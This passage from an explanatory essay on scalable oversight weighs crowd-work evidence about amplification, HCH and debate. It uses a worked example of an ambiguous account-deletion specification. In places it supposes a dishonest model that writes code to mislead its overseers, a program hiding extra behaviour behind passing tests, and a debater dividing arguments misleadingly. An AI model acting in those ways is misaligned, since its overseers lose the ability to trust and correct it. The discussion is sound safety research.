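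Practice at dividing tasks helps only if the model can learn which divisions were bad. A relay player eventually finds out whether Project Euler accepts the answer. But when a tree of subtasks is used to choose a transit system, good and bad divisions may both lead to a confident recommendation, and the model will learn to imitate either.

Giving workers more time and context would prevent more of the crowd failures than any other change. Shah said he would have been much more hopeful about the relay if turns had lasted 30 minutes. In the experiments on shared codebases, agents that saw each other's requests avoided most of the loss from working in parallel. But human workers cannot have unlimited time, because they must supply many examples for the model to learn from. Yudkowsky's understanding was that Christiano's plan allowed a day per example, since people would produce too few if each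 took a month.

Safety is another reason to limit context. A long text might corrupt the worker who reads it, for example with a threat or a clever but bad philosophical argument, and that worker could then pass it on. Christiano considered a version in which each worker can receive only a limited number of different messages. He guessed that $10^8$ possible messages would probably be safe and $10^{30}$ probably unsafe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^8$ two-word messages and $10^{28}$ seven-word messages, and the one-line specification of moveElement has 12 words. Workers could still pass along longer texts without reading them, but each would understand far less of the project than Alice did.

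The crowd evidence therefore counts more against the version of amplification designed to resist corruption than against a version with generous context. A defender of amplification cannot answer objections about coherence by citing the version with generous context and then answer objections about safety by citing the other.

### The assumptions at stake

Each of the three failures in crowds threatens a different assumption behind amplification:

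| Failure in crowds | Assumption it threatens | Result if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of global coherence | Workers can answer subquestions well without knowing about the other branches | Sound answers rest on incompatible premises |
| Hidden integration errors | If every step passes a check, the combined answer is right | The model learns a wrong answer that nobody has questioned |
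| Dependence on a skilled coordinator | A weak worker at the root can divide the question well, and so can everyone below who splits one | Workers answer the wrong questions, however well they answer them |

Coherence is the easiest of these to improve, because workers can share a list of definitions and assumptions. Christiano also argued that branches do not need a direct line of communication. A worker who needs to know what another branch concluded can ask for all of that branch's work to be rerun as a subquestion. This is wasteful, but amplification can tolerate the waste. However, it only works if the worker suspects that the other branch matters.

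A bad division can also look sensible. Suppose a worker has to answer an AI assistant's question, "What does the user want me to do?", and splits it into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action best serves those values?" The two answers seem to settle the question, but the assistant would be acting on its own approximate account of the user's values, which may be wrong, instead of on what the user wants it to do. The worker would need to know something about AI safety to see the danger.

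Debate demands less of people than amplification does. In an ideal debate, an AI system divides the task, so a good division only has to exist, and a judge only has to be able to check its smallest parts. In HCH, the workers have to find the division themselves. If they were told the best one at every step, HCH would become similar to an ideal debate. Crowds' lack of planning skill is therefore stronger evidence against amplification than against debate, although debate has its own problem with obfuscated arguments.

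### A specification with two readings

Suppose an online shop uses a question tree to check a program whose specification reads, "Warn the owners of accounts that have been inactive for a year, then delete the accounts." The worker at the root asks two subquestions: does the program delete inactive accounts, and does it warn their owners first?

The first worker sees code that deletes accounts with no purchases in the past year, and answers yes because "inactive" could mean that. The second worker sees code that sends warnings to people who have not logged in for a year, and answers yes for the same reason. The worker at the root combines the answers and approves the program. A customer who logs in every week but has bought nothing for a year will lose the account without a warning.

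Nobody has made a false statement, and each answer would pass a check against its own question. Adding copies could make the error harder to catch. Suppose each copy has an 80 percent chance of adopting the reading that fits the code in front of it, and otherwise adopts the other reading and objects. With one copy on each of the two questions, the error stays hidden 64 percent of the time. With three copies on each and a majority vote, it stays hidden about 80 percent of the time, and with enough voters it almost always does, because the vote discards the objections that would have revealed it. If the same six copies instead passed every objection to the root, the error would stay hidden only 26 percent of the time.

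Shared conventions would help here. If every copy took "inactive" to mean "has not logged in", whatever code it was reading, the first worker would reject the deletion code. A shared procedure could also require workers to state how they understood each important term, so the worker at the root would see both definitions and notice the conflict. CrowdCode's workers did not have this advantage.

The tree still could not find out which reading the shop's owner intended. If every copy chose the wrong one, the corrected program would be consistent but wrong. Ought considered letting workers ask for clarification, which would solve this problem if someone noticed the ambiguity and the owner could answer. Otherwise, the tree's "yes" becomes a training example, and the model learns to approve programs like this one. Because it trains only on the final answer, it doesn't learn that there were two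 readings.

A skilled coordinator would probably have caught the error by defining "inactive" before splitting the question. That definition takes one sentence here, but for a city's transit system, someone would have to work out which of a great many undefined terms could change the answer.

### Workers who mislead

Crowd workers were sometimes careless or lazy, but few tried to deceive anyone. Oversight of AI has to work even if the model helping the overseer tries to mislead them. Ought's experiments with dishonest experts and the debates about physics tested this, but the studies of programming crowds did not.

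The findings from crowds therefore carry over to amplification unevenly. If honest workers can't keep a project coherent, dishonest ones won't do better, so the failures remain relevant. The successes are less informative because NTT's workers could rely on the descriptions they received, and a reviewer had no reason to suspect that a colleague had designed a flaw to pass inspection. In the online shop example, a dishonest model could have written the two pieces of code so that each suggested a different meaning of "inactive".

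Tests would give less protection as well. Yudkowsky imagined a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. Anyone can check that it solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else. He thought an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, but would be harder to produce than a system that outperforms the person. Christiano agreed that exact imitation was not plausible. He wanted a more capable overseer with some view of the model's internal reasoning, and methods for finding situations where the model would behave badly. He considered both hard problems, and his approach would also need amplification to work.

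Even honest workers can spread something misleading. Wentworth imagines a worker far down the tree who ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, then adds a persuasive argument. If each of the 625 workers at the bottom of the 781-node tree had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing such a message, at least one would appear in about 46 percent of trees. The message would still have to persuade four more readers to reach a final answer, but larger trees produce more of these messages, and the most persuasive ones travel furthest whether or not they are true. Christiano recognized this danger too. Regular experiments would help weed out false messages, and Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a tree that could run them.

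### Decomposition in current research

In 2018, Christiano hoped that within one or two years there would be good demonstrations that people could learn to divide tasks like inventing an optimization method. When someone asked two years later whether they had appeared, he thought the work was making reasonable progress on easier questions but said it was "much slower than I had hoped".

Decomposition is nevertheless still part of scalable oversight, the field that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. Debate protocols such as the 2025 prover-estimator method depend on it, and researchers were still refining these protocols in 2026.

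Other oversight research does not depend on dividing questions. In a "sandwiching" experiment, non-experts try to get expert-level work from a model that knows more than they do, and researchers compare the result with answers or expert judgments they held back. The non-experts may split up the problem, question the model, compare several answers or use another technique. Researchers could use such an experiment to test Wentworth's prediction about the business owner and the lawyer directly, and to find out whether splitting the problem helps more than an ordinary conversation with the model.

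In recent debate protocols, the AI system that defends an answer also divides the argument, so the person no longer needs a coordinator's skill. But the person is supervising that system, and it may have reasons to divide the argument misleadingly.
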